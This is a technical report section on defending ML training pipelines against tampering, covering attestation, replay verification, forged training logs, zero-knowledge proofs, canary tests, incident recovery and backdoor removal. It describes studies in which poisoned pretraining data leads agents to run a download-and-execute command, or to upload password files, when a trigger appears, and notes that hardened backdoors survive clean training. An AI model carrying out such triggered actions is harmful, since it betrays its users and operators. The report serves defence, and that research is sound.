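Trusted execution environments for training usually combine a confidential virtual machine with a GPU that has a matching protected mode. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system never holds. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of NVIDIA's design by observing an H100 GPU in operation. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system on the same GPU and Intel's TDX, which provides the confidential virtual machine. Attestation works roughly as follows:

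1. The processor hashes the virtual machine's image as it starts.
2. The GPU starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It agrees encryption keys with the driver inside the virtual machine and hides most of its control registers from the host.
3. The virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report. The signing key derives from a secret fused into the chip at the factory, and a chain of five certificates links it to NVIDIA. As *EnclaveX* (2026) explains, the report includes a random number from the request, so an attacker can't reuse an old report.
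4. A verifier compares the report's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware, and rejects the GPU if any differ.
5. The training program hashes the dataset, architecture, settings and tokenizer that it reads, and the weights that it writes.
6. The processor's attestation system signs a statement, called a quote, that covers the virtual machine's hash and the program's measurements, including the GPU's evidence.

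The promotion gate that receives the weights checks the quote and compares each hash with the approved value. An administrator who controls the host can still stop the job, but can't replace the training script or edit a record without changing a hash.

The processor measures the virtual machine only at startup. An engineer who can log in, or an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running program, could alter the computation without changing that measurement. The image should therefore allow no remote logins, and the training zone still needs its network isolation.

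Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so the program must hash each record as it arrives from an untrusted disk, often in random order. Chantasantitam and colleagues combine the records' hashes so that reading order doesn't matter, as Sentry does, but they multiply instead of adding. They also hash each record together with its index number, so swapping two records changes the result.

They report that their measurements add less than 11% to the time for common operations, on top of the overhead of TDX itself. Some dataset operations slowed down much more. Calculating statistics for a collection of books took 5.5 hours without the measurements and 9.6 hours with them, an increase of 74%. (The paper gives 42.5% because it divides the extra time by the longer total.) When the dataset fitted in protected memory, the program could hash it once, and the extra time was negligible. The largest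 model they trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, though they also fine-tuned one with 8 billion.

### What protected training costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the protection itself on larger models. They trained on one host with eight B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off:

| Model and number format | Seconds per step, unprotected | Seconds per step, protected | Increase |
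|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 | 15.8 | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, mostly 8-bit | 14.5 | 18.0 | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 | 2.40 | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in the technology, but they describe their method in detail, and their paired runs differed only in the protection used.

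The extra time went on encrypting what the GPUs sent each other, while the arithmetic ran at the same speed. When several GPUs train copies of a model on different examples, they must add up their gradients, the proposed changes to the weights, at every step. They commonly do this with a ring all-reduce, in which each GPU repeatedly passes a piece of the total to its neighbour. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, calculate that with n GPUs, each one performs 4(n − 1) encryption and authentication operations per exchange. The largest GPT-2 model made 142 exchanges per training step, so with four GPUs, each one performed 1,704 of these operations per step.

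In Lee and colleagues' tests on four GPUs, protection made training 8.68 times slower on average and 41.6 times slower for that GPT-2 model. Sending the data in fewer, larger pieces reduced the GPT-2 slowdown to about three times. These slowdowns are far larger than the 11% to 24% on the B200s, but Lee and colleagues had to imitate the encryption with their own GPU programs because NVIDIA had not released the necessary drivers. They also trained GPT-2 on one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to overlap with the communication. The newer measurements are probably the better guide for a single modern host.

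A 13% overhead would add about 12 days to the example pretraining run. However, that run needs hundreds of hosts, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between hosts. They explain that the protected mode prevents network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so the data must take a slower route through the processor, at about 10 GB per second for each GPU.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could slow training. If each host has eight GPUs and holds a full copy of the 70-billion-parameter model, the gradients take up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. A ring all-reduce makes each host send about twice that, or 280 GB, at every step. At 10 GB per second per GPU, this takes 3.5 seconds, nearly half of a 7.8-second step. Training software can overlap some of this communication with computation, so the slowdown could be slight or severe. The developer should measure it on a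 few dozen hosts before committing to a 90-day run. Asad and Grunseid expect a new standard for attaching devices to confidential virtual machines to restore the fast route, but their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

Outsiders can't fully inspect the GPU's protection because most of its firmware is secret. Gu and colleagues found that one channel between the driver and the GPU encrypts the content of commands but leaves the accompanying metadata readable and editable. An attacker who controls the host might therefore repeat, reorder or omit commands. That could damage a training run, though planting a chosen backdoor this way would be much harder. Gu and colleagues, who reported their findings to NVIDIA, tested a single GPU and could not determine how well the closed-source software that carries most computing work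 protects its data.

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that require physical access to a server to put a small device between its processor and memory. Battering RAM redirects memory addresses so that an attacker can read or replay protected data. WireTap and TEE.fail record encrypted memory traffic and use repeated patterns in it to recover the keys that sign attestations. WireTap worked on Intel servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the method to newer Intel and AMD servers, where a stolen key also undermines claims about the attached NVIDIA GPUs. The equipment cost about $50 to $1,000.

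Intel, AMD and NVIDIA took the position that these products are not meant to stop such physical attacks. Researchers differ on which physical attacks they exclude. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude both devices on the memory connection and physically swapped GPUs. Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who may have physical access to the host and can remove GPUs, and exclude only sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip's package.

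An attacker with a stolen key could sign a quote for a training run that never took place, or use one machine's key to vouch for another machine. The example developer should therefore accept quotes only from chips in its own inventory, in a building where it controls or audits who can open the servers. On rented machines, attestation protects well against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but much less well against the cloud company's own technicians.

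### Repeating part of the run

Recomputation requires less trust in the hardware. A second team restores a checkpoint, repeats the training steps that followed it on the same data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Two untampered runs rarely give identical weights, which makes the comparison difficult.

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which part finishes first, the chip model, the software version and the number of GPUs. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences can grow.

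Deterministic replay removes these differences. The team uses the same chips, software image, number of GPUs, random seeds and data order, and chooses versions of each operation that always add numbers in the same order, though these can be slower. The team also has to switch off any software that picks the fastest version of an operation by timing it, or make it repeat its earlier choices. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU's protected mode disables one of the timers such software uses, so a protected run and an unprotected replay could use different versions.

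Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in 2024 that a training run can be replayed exactly on a different type of GPU. They calculated in higher precision than they needed, rounded the results, and recorded which way to round the borderline cases. The largest model they tested had 117 million parameters.

Exact replay lets the team compare hashes. If the job also records a 32-byte hash of the weights after every step, the whole record takes up only 32 MB. If a replay's hash differs from the recorded one at the end of a 10,000-step segment, the team can find the first wrong step in about 14 comparisons by repeatedly halving the range. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) discusses "optimistic" schemes, which accept a result unless someone successfully disputes it, and describes them as harder to apply to training than to ordinary use of a model because training involves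 far more computation and data.

The alternative is to accept any replay that ends close enough to the recorded weights. This is easier to arrange, but Allen and colleagues warn that two sets of weights can be close together and still behave differently, so an attacker might look for malicious weights within the permitted distance.

### Checkpoints and sampling in the example pipeline

A replay needs the optimiser's state as well as the weights. At 14 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of the example model is about 0.98 TB. The cost of keeping them depends on how often the developer saves one, here at $20 per terabyte per month:

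| Checkpoint kept every | Number | Storage | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1,000,000 | 980 PB | $19.6 million |
| 250 steps | 4,000 | 3.9 PB | $78,000 |
| 10,000 steps | 100 | 98 TB | $2,000 |

The example developer keeps 100 checkpoints, which divide the run into segments of 21.6 hours each. Replaying five segments takes 4.5 days on a cluster as large as the original. The team must choose the segments at random after the training job has committed to its checkpoints, or an attacker could tamper with segments that won't be replayed.

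If an attacker altered one segment, replaying five catches it 5% of the time. If the attacker altered five segments, the chance that a replay of ten includes at least one of them is

1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96),

or about 42%. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered segment, the developer would have to replay 95 of the 100.

Sampling therefore works best against attackers who spread their changes out. If an intruder scattered 250 poisoned documents at random through the run, as Souly and colleagues did, the documents would fall in about 92 of the 100 segments, and replaying two segments would almost certainly include at least one of the documents. But each step of the example run reads about 26 million tokens, and the 250 documents contain only 420,000, so they would all fit in a single step. Souly and colleagues' result doesn't show that poisoning concentrated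 in this way would work. If it does, an attacker would probably place the documents near the end of the run, where less training remains to weaken their effect. The developer could replay the last few segments every time and choose the rest at random.

Replaying the segment of training that includes a few inserted documents may not reveal them unless the replay is exact. Three extra documents among 260 billion tokens may change the weights by less than ordinary rounding differences do, and the documents would then go undetected under any tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding.

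The replay also needs its own administrators and a separately built copy of the software. If someone had altered the shared copy of PyTorch, as former colleagues accuse ByteDance's intern of doing, a replay using that copy would reproduce the sabotage, and its results would match the original run's.

For post-training, the developer may be able to repeat all the supervised fine-tuning instead of only a sample. A fine-tuning set the size of Olmo 3's, with 45 billion tokens, would take about 1,700 of the example run's steps, or less than four hours. Reinforcement learning takes longer because the model has to generate its own answers.

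### Forged training logs

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses replay to give outsiders evidence that a training run took place. The trainer keeps a log of checkpoints and of the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some of the steps. The scheme tolerates small differences in the results because honest replays don't match exactly. Its security depends on the unproven assumption that faking a convincing log takes at least as much work as training the model.

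Later attacks showed that forging a training log can take less computation than training the model. A forger who already has the finished weights can invent a series of checkpoints leading to them, then craft training examples that push the weights from one invented checkpoint to roughly the next. The remaining error goes undetected because it falls within the verifier's tolerance. A forger could use such a log to claim that a backdoored model came from an ordinary run.

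A signed manifest blocks the simplest forgery, because the forger can't use invented examples, but the forger might still choose a convenient order for the approved ones. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which makes this harder by requiring the trainer to commit in advance to the random seed that determines the starting weights and the data order. Models also temporarily memorize recent training data, so at each checkpoint the model should predict recent examples slightly better than those it has not yet reached. The verifier can test this with much less computing than a replay.

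Choi and colleagues reported that their checks caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning. But the memory test mainly shows that the model was trained on the listed data. If an intruder added 250 unlisted documents, the model would still have memorized the listed ones, so detecting the addition would require an exact replay of the training segment that used them.

### What SciCheck adds

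*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines replay with a statistical test. One scientist trains a model and another verifies it. The verifier first trains a reference model with the same settings and records statistics about the gradients at each step. A detector trained on these statistics then checks the submitted run for anything unusual. Separately, the verifier repeats ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps. The trainer commits to the checkpoints for each epoch, or pass through the data, by publishing a Merkle root.

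They tested three small networks, with between 100,000 and 500,000 parameters, against three kinds of cheating. The trainer either corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of the training labels or images, reversed the sign of the same share of gradient values at every step, or skipped the same share of the run and filled in the record with copied statistics. Overall, the scheme missed between 4% and 6% of dishonest runs, depending on the network. It wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one network and none for the other two.

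Nearly all of this came from the replay, but the statistical test also caught strong sign reversal. One of its measures divides the square of the average gradient value by the average squared value. Reversing a share s of the signs leaves every squared value unchanged but multiplies the average by 1 − 2s, so it multiplies the measure by (1 − 2s)². When 10% of the signs are reversed, the measure keeps 64% of its normal value, and the test usually missed the change. At 30%, the measure should keep only 16%, and the test caught every such run. None of the statistical detectors could tell a partly invented run from an honest one, because the invented part used genuine statistics.

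If a trainer has invented a share s of the segments, the chance that k random replays all miss them is at most about (1 − s)^k. With 10% invented and ten replays, this is 35%. In the experiments, between 31% and 49% of such runs passed. A verifier who wants a 95% chance of catching them needs 29 replays. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer who tampers with only one segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor, is caught 1.5% to 12% of the time.

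Their results also show that a tolerance for replay error can let skipped training steps go undetected. They divide the distance between the replayed and recorded endpoints by the distance the weights moved during the replay, so a completely invented segment scores 1. For image networks, honest replays varied enough that the permitted error ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One segment scored 0.58 and passed under a limit of 0.65, even though the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

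A builder would need to close some gaps in the scheme. If the verifier reveals the chosen segments one epoch at a time, the trainer knows after the tenth that nobody will check the rest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding independently for each segment whether to check it. The scheme also doesn't require each segment to start where the previous one ended, so a trainer could submit segments from one run and the weights from another. Comparing the hashes at the joins would prevent this. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the scheme against logs forged to pass a replay, the method earlier attackers used to defeat proof-of-learning.

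Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run. For the example developer, that would mean at least another 90 days on the full cluster to support a statistical test that added little. The more useful contributions are the formula for choosing the number of replays and the commitments made during training, which let the trainer delete most checkpoints early. Storage fell by a factor of 5 to 17 in the experiments. With only 98 TB to store, the example developer could keep everything for later investigations.

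### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that someone performed a computation correctly without revealing the private data it used. For training, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights, and proves that a stated procedure produced those weights from that dataset. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the training or trust the chips or the people who ran them.

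This requires the developer to translate every operation into equations that the proof system can handle. These systems usually replace ordinary floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, which makes the results slightly less accurate. Functions that involve more than addition and multiplication need special treatment, such as lookup tables. Allen and colleagues consider training much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because training is long, often random, and carries its state from each step to the next. Kaizen, one of the systems they cover, combines the proofs for many steps into one. In its published test on an image network with 10 million parameters, proving each step took about 15 minutes.

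In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) avoid most of that work by proving only the small updates made in LoRA fine-tuning. They report that proving a step on 2,048 tokens took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds. The final proof was 4 to 6 MB and took less than 200 milliseconds to verify. Converting to fixed-point numbers made the model's predictions slightly worse, raising perplexity by 2% to 3%. Independent replication would increase confidence in these results, partly because the paper's survey of related work includes off-topic material on Wi-Fi sensing and handwriting recognition.

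At the faster of those speeds, one prover would need about 13 months for 2.1 million fine-tuning examples of 2,048 tokens each. The example pretraining corpus would take about 6,800 years, even if proving full training took no longer per token than proving LoRA training. A developer could divide the work among many machines, but proving pretraining would still be too expensive to be practical.

Proofs about the dataset may be useful sooner than proofs of training, because proving a simple fact about the dataset can require much less computation. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, in which a developer proves that its committed weights resulted from training on its committed data, and then answers auditors' questions with further proofs. For example, a developer might prove that no vendor supplied more than 1% of a fine-tuning set, without showing the auditor the set or naming the vendors.

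The table compares the methods for the example pretraining run.

| Method | What the verifier must trust | Cost | Largest model trained in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | The chip makers, the building's physical security and the program inside | About 12 extra days at 13%, plus unmeasured delays between hosts | About 43 billion parameters, on one host |
| Replay of ten segments | The replay team, its software and the random selection | Nine days on an equal cluster | 117 million for exact replay, 500,000 for SciCheck |
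| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system and the software that implements it | Thousands of years of one prover's time | 10 million for full training |

A developer can combine the methods, for instance by pretraining in protected hardware and replaying the final segments elsewhere. An attacker who stole an attestation key would then also have to avoid or deceive the team doing the replay.

### A faithful run on poisoned data

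If a vendor hid 250 poisoned documents in a delivery and two approvers accepted it, all three methods would report success. The protected machine would attest that it used the approved dataset, a replay would produce the same backdoored weights, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the weights came from the committed data.

Verification helps narrow the search for the cause once someone finds a backdoor. If an exact replay or a sound proof covers the whole run, investigators can rule out hidden changes during training and concentrate on the recorded data, code and settings. If the developer replayed only ten of a hundred segments, investigators still have to consider hidden changes in the other ninety.

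## Testing the defences and recovering from tampering

Investigators can trace a backdoor to its source only if the controls and records were working before the attack. The pipeline's owner or an outside assessor can test them in advance by attacking the pipeline in small, harmless ways.

| Test | Pass condition | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Try an unapproved write from every role | Storage refuses it, and an alert names the account within minutes | If the write succeeds, the map of the pipeline is missing a permission; if no alert follows, an attacker could keep trying unnoticed |
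| Change one byte in a shard | The training job rejects the shard before training on it | The job doesn't check hashes, or checks a different copy from the one it reads |
| Plant known-bad records among incoming data | The filters catch about their usual share from every source | Someone has weakened a filter or exempted a source, or the filter no longer suits the data |
| Submit an unsigned artifact | The promotion gate blocks or quarantines it, and no job can read it | The gate only issues warnings, or files can go around it |
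| Restore an old dataset version from backup | Every shard matches the recorded root hash, and a small job can train on the result | The backup is incomplete, altered or unreadable |

The write test should cover programs as well as people. The example pipeline has seven staff roles, six service accounts (such as the crawler's) and five stores. Testing each role and service account against each store takes 65 attempts, which a script can make in minutes.

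In the other 13, each account tries once to reduce the approvals required for a dataset change from two to one. The script should also try indirect routes, such as uploading a second version of a shard under the same name or editing a cleaning job's code.

For the one-byte test, the assessor should alter a shard in an unlocked copy of a small dataset, because the lock on the real dataset should prevent the edit, leaving the hash check untested. The assessor should then repeat the test after the job has started, because some jobs check hashes only at the beginning. Another useful test is to replace the whole dataset with last year's version and its valid old manifest, which the job should also reject.

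The gate should reject unsigned files, files signed by the wrong person, and correctly signed models that the developer has withdrawn. OWASP points out that an inventory of a model's components blocks nothing until an organisation sets up a gate or review that uses it.

Restoring the example pipeline's corpus takes about three hours at 10 GB per second. The four storage administrators should not take part in the test, since the developer might have to suspend their accounts after a real attack. The team should also restore an old checkpoint and resume training from it for a few steps.

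### Planted records

Banerjee and Aarne call the filter test "canary testing". Suppose the filters normally catch 95% of one kind of bad record. If the assessor plants 200, the filters should catch about 190. An alarm set for 180 or fewer catches would go off by chance in less than 1% of tests. If someone had weakened the filters so that they caught only 85%, it would go off in about 98% of tests.

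A targeted change can be hard to detect from an overall count. If an attacker exempts one website and only five of the 200 planted records appear to come from it, the count falls by at most five. The assessor should therefore plant enough records in each important source to judge that source separately.

A separate team should write new records for each test, so that nobody can tune a filter to them. Each record needs an identifier that survives conversion to plain text. The team can then remove any test records that pass the filters, and the promotion gate can reject a dataset that still contains one.

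### What the logs must contain

After an alarm, investigators need the logs to answer three questions:

- What changed? Each entry should give the file, its hash before and after the change, the time, and the version of the program that made the change.
- Who or what changed it? The entry should name the account, machine and login session, the approvers, and the person who started the program or AI agent.
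- Which models consumed it? Each training job should record its dataset's root hash, the step at which it read each shard, and the hash of every checkpoint it saved.

AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends keeping records of who changed training data, what they changed and when. Developers may neglect to record when the data is read, because many systems log only writes.

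Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full history might include the weights, gradients, optimiser state, random seeds and data batch at every training step, but expect this to overwhelm storage. Tracing a shard takes much less storage. At 100 bytes per entry, a record of when the example job read each of its 1,048,576 shards would take about 105 MB. If the job shuffles documents across shards, the log must also include the random seed and the version of the shuffling program, so that investigators can reconstruct the order of the documents.

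An account must not be able to alter the log of its own actions. If the allegations against the ByteDance intern are true, the file dates and training logs on the affected machines would have misled anyone who relied on them.

Each machine should therefore send its log entries immediately to a separate server that accepts additions but not edits or deletions. In the example pipeline, the security team should run that server, because the four administrators control the machines it monitors. Numbering the entries makes it possible to see if any are missing, and an alert when a machine stops sending them exposes an attacker who has turned off its logging. To test this, an administrator can attempt an unapproved write and then try to delete the record of it.

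The developer should keep these logs for as long as anyone uses a model trained on the data. OWASP also suggests recording which people and groups had access to an asset throughout its life. If an attacker keeps a write out of the logs, investigators can at least list the accounts that could have made it.

### Recovery in order

1. Freeze writes to data, code, settings and weights. Close the promotion gates, pause training, and copy the affected machines' disks before anyone rebuilds them.
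2. Revoke the suspected account's credentials, along with any that it could have read or created.
3. Trace every dataset, checkpoint and model that used the tampered data.
4. Choose the last clean checkpoint, meaning the latest one saved before the job first read that data.
5. Retrain from that checkpoint on repaired data, using software rebuilt from approved code.
6. Sign the new checkpoints and weights, and add the old hashes to the list of withdrawn versions.

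Freezing comes before closing accounts because an attacker who notices accounts closing may use the remaining ones to destroy evidence. Revocation must cover more than passwords. The agents that broke into Hugging Face connected an outside machine to its private network, and removing a machine like that is as important as replacing the credential that let it in. If the attacker could use a signing identity, the developer must also recheck everything signed with it since the theft.

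Tracing should extend to models that were never trained on the tampered shard, because an affected model may have generated synthetic training data for them or served as their starting point.

Incomplete tracing can make retraining useless. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data was manipulated. Even when investigators had found 80% of the manipulated data, retraining without it failed to remove the harm. For example, if an attacker plants 1,250 documents and the developer finds 1,000, the remaining 250 may be enough to implant the backdoor again. The developer should therefore rehash the whole corpus and review everything the compromised account touched before restarting the run.

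### How much training is lost

Suppose an attacker edits a shard in the example pipeline. The job doesn't check hashes as it reads, and it first reads the shard on day 20 of the 90-day run. A periodic check finds the change on day 60. The number of days to repeat depends on which checkpoints the developer kept:

| Checkpoints available on day 60 | Last clean checkpoint | Days repeated | Run ends |
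|---|---|---|---|
| One every 21.6 hours since the start | Day 19.8 | 40.2 | Day 130 |
| One every 15 days, and all from the last 14 days | Day 15 | 45 | Day 135 |
| Only those from the last 14 days | None | 60 | Day 150 |

In the last case, the oldest surviving checkpoint dates from day 46, after the job had trained on the tampered shard, so training must start again. Keeping all the checkpoints costs about $2,000 a month and saves almost 20 days on the full cluster. Keeping fewer of the older ones saves nearly as much time.

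The first row also depends on the log of reads. If the developer knew only that someone edited the shard on day 12, it would have to return to the checkpoint from day 11.7 and repeat 48.3 days. If it knew neither when the shard was edited nor when it was read, it could not safely use any checkpoint.

These figures exclude the time spent investigating. Once the developer has removed the attacker's access and rebuilt the software, it can start retraining from day 19.8 while analysts study the altered shard. If they find after three days that the change was harmless, the original run can resume from day 60 with three days lost, the same as if the cluster had stood idle. If the change was malicious, three days of retraining are already done.

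### When retraining can be avoided

A developer that finds a tampered shard before the training job reads it can replace the shard. If an attacker swapped the finished weights, the developer can restore the signed copy. If an attacker tampered with a fine-tuning set, the developer needs to repeat only that fine-tuning stage and the stages after it.

The change may also be harmless. Analysts can compare the shard with a backup, but they should examine every record that differs, because a single shard can contain all the poisoned records an attack needs.

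It is harder to decide whether to keep a model that trained on poisoned data and hope that later training or a targeted repair will remove the effect. Keeping the model would save 40 days in the example, but recent experiments give little reason to rely on either method.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this from the beginning of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poisoned documents, such as a note about a software fix, stated in ordinary prose that file paths containing "anthropic" required a command that downloads and runs an outside script. The researchers then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents.

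An attack counted as successful if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts at a request. For the largest model, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Smaller models had lower rates, at 51.9% and 13.1% after the final stage. When the trigger was a rare string, the rate in the largest model was much lower, at 10.5%.

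Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. AWS advises comparing each new model with earlier versions on the same tests, which can reveal crude damage but would have missed it. The attack also rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. A developer therefore can't find the last clean checkpoint by testing pretraining checkpoints for the behaviour, and has to rely on the logs.

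A poisoning rate of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 in the gibberish experiment. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the attack succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters or malicious commands that adapt to the situation.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied the case where a developer unknowingly starts from a backdoored model. They trained coding agents to upload a file of passwords whenever they saw a certain comment in code. They then fine-tuned the agents on clean data for 3,000 updates, trained them with reinforcement learning for 150 steps, and tested each on 100 inputs containing that comment.

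| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 7 billion, with a hardened backdoor | Not given | 74% | 76% |

Before release, the researchers trained the model further to strengthen its response to the trigger and make ordinary training less likely to disturb the backdoor. They did this without access to the developer's data. Changes of one or two percentage points mean little with 100 test inputs, but reinforcement learning clearly failed to remove the backdoor completely.

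Clean fine-tuning weakened these backdoors much more than those of Hu and colleagues, but the two scores are not comparable. Zhan and colleagues gave the agent one attempt at each input. If attempts were independent, a 7% chance of success on each would mean a 90% chance of at least one success in 32. A 7% success rate may therefore be enough for an attacker who can place the trigger in many code files.

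A developer cannot predict how much clean training would be enough to remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues used clean text to weaken their language-switching backdoor, its decline depended on how they had spread the poisoned data across batches. One version of the backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

### Whether unlearning works better

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the model. Pawelczyk et al. (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, concluded that they currently offer "limited benefit over retraining". *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on a small image classifier whose owner had already identified the poisoned images, and found that results varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. When the number of mislabelled images rose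 from 2,500 to 5,000, one method no longer preserved the model's accuracy.

Tampering can sometimes be undone even when only part of the manipulated data has been identified. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that the method Selective Synaptic Dampening removed one simple trigger attack when given only 10% of the manipulated data. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version of the method that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

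The most encouraging recent result for language models requires the developer to know the trigger, which it may be able to find in the altered shard. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each containing up to eight backdoors. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the samples without changing the text that followed. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. The same amount of training on text without the trigger had no effect.

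Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant backdoors of their own and remove them, hoping to disable an attacker's unknown ones too. In their tests, removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a trigger for German text also disabled one for French. Backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds, so the method may work less well against attacks that use a fixed command. All the triggers consisted of three unusual words, however, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such phrases.

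A repair can also appear to work when it has only changed what the trigger makes the model do. One common method trains the model to make the poisoned answers less likely. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports that this often leaves the trigger active but linked to a different output. A test that checks only for the original output would then wrongly pass the model. The developer should instead compare the model's answers to many prompts with and without the trigger, and look for any consistent difference.

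If the developer has to keep a repaired model in service during the 40 days of retraining, it should limit what the model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in a sandbox with few permissions, allowing only commands on an approved list, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These limits would block the download command even if the repair had not removed the backdoor.

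## Choosing a set of controls and what they cost

Few builders can afford every control, and many don't need them all. The right set depends on who might attack, how often the data changes and what the finished model can do. Three invented builders illustrate the range:

- a four-person team that fine-tunes an open 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, to draft replies to customers' emails;
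- a software company that ranks job applicants for 2,000 employers, and retrains its model every week on their hiring decisions;
- a frontier developer that expects attacks from foreign intelligence services, and has a pipeline like the example one.

| | Small team | Weekly retrainer | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt first | Fixed hash and safe file format for the base model | Saved data and model from every week, with a rehearsed rollback | Fewer writers, and two approvals for data, code and settings |
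| Second | Tight limits on what the released model can do | A cap on each customer's share, and a week's hold on new data | Isolated zones with separate administrators |
| Third | A second person's approval for data, code and prompts | Automatic comparison of each new model with older ones | Signed records, and hash checks as jobs read data |
| Fourth | Disposable training machine with pinned packages | Two approvals for changes to code, tests and limits | Replay of post-training and the last pretraining segments |
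| Attack still open | Backdoor in the base model | Patient customers who stay under the limits | Poison that a trusted supplier or employee submits properly |
| Main cost | Staff time | Older training data | Computing time and slower research |

### A small team adapting an open model

At 30 seconds per example, one person can read this team's whole dataset in about 17 hours, so the team doesn't need to sample. Hashing the 16 GB base model takes about 16 seconds. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, also requires builders to rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use. An organisation that deploys a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing.

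Neither step removes a backdoor trained into the base model. The hardened backdoor that Zhan and colleagues tested still worked about three quarters of the time after clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The released model should therefore have limited permissions. Tan and colleagues recommend granting only the minimum, restricting access to files and the network, and keeping central logs. For example, an email assistant can be allowed to draft replies but not to send them or run commands.

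The team should also control the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every request. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker who can replace the prompt can put a backdoor's trigger in it, which would activate the backdoor for every user.

Replay teams and secret filters would be excessive here. Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to frontier developers, partly to spare smaller projects unnecessary costs.

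### A company that retrains every week

Nobody can read 200,000 hiring decisions a week, so people have to approve the rules and let a program apply them. If the company uses at most 400 decisions from any employer, four times the average of 100, ten hostile accounts can supply no more than 2% of the week's data. ETSI requires developers to repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning.

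AWS advises companies to compare models with earlier ones and to watch for shifts in their training data. Comparing only with last week's model would miss a gradual attack. Suppose the program lets the model's rate of recommending one agency's applicants rise by 2% a week, relative to the week before. After a year, the rate could be 2.8 times as high (1.02⁵²) without triggering an alarm. The company should also compare each model with a fixed reference from several months earlier, and require two people to approve any change of reference.

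Rare triggers are harder to catch. Ten employers could consistently favour CVs that contain an unusual phrase, and the model might learn to do the same. Testing would not reveal this unless the test set contained the phrase.

Recovery is easier if the company trains from scratch each week instead of continuing from last week's weights. If it discovers in week 16 that poisoned data arrived in week 10, it can delete that data and train once. A company that updates the same weights every week would have to return to the week 9 model and repeat seven updates.

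### A frontier developer facing state attackers

For the example pipeline, the extra costs over a 90-day run might look like this, assuming 4,096 GPUs at $2 an hour each and staff at $150 an hour:

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for raw data, extra versions, a training copy and checkpoints | $29,300 a month | $88,000 |
| Approvals and slower debugging | 960 hours | $144,000 |
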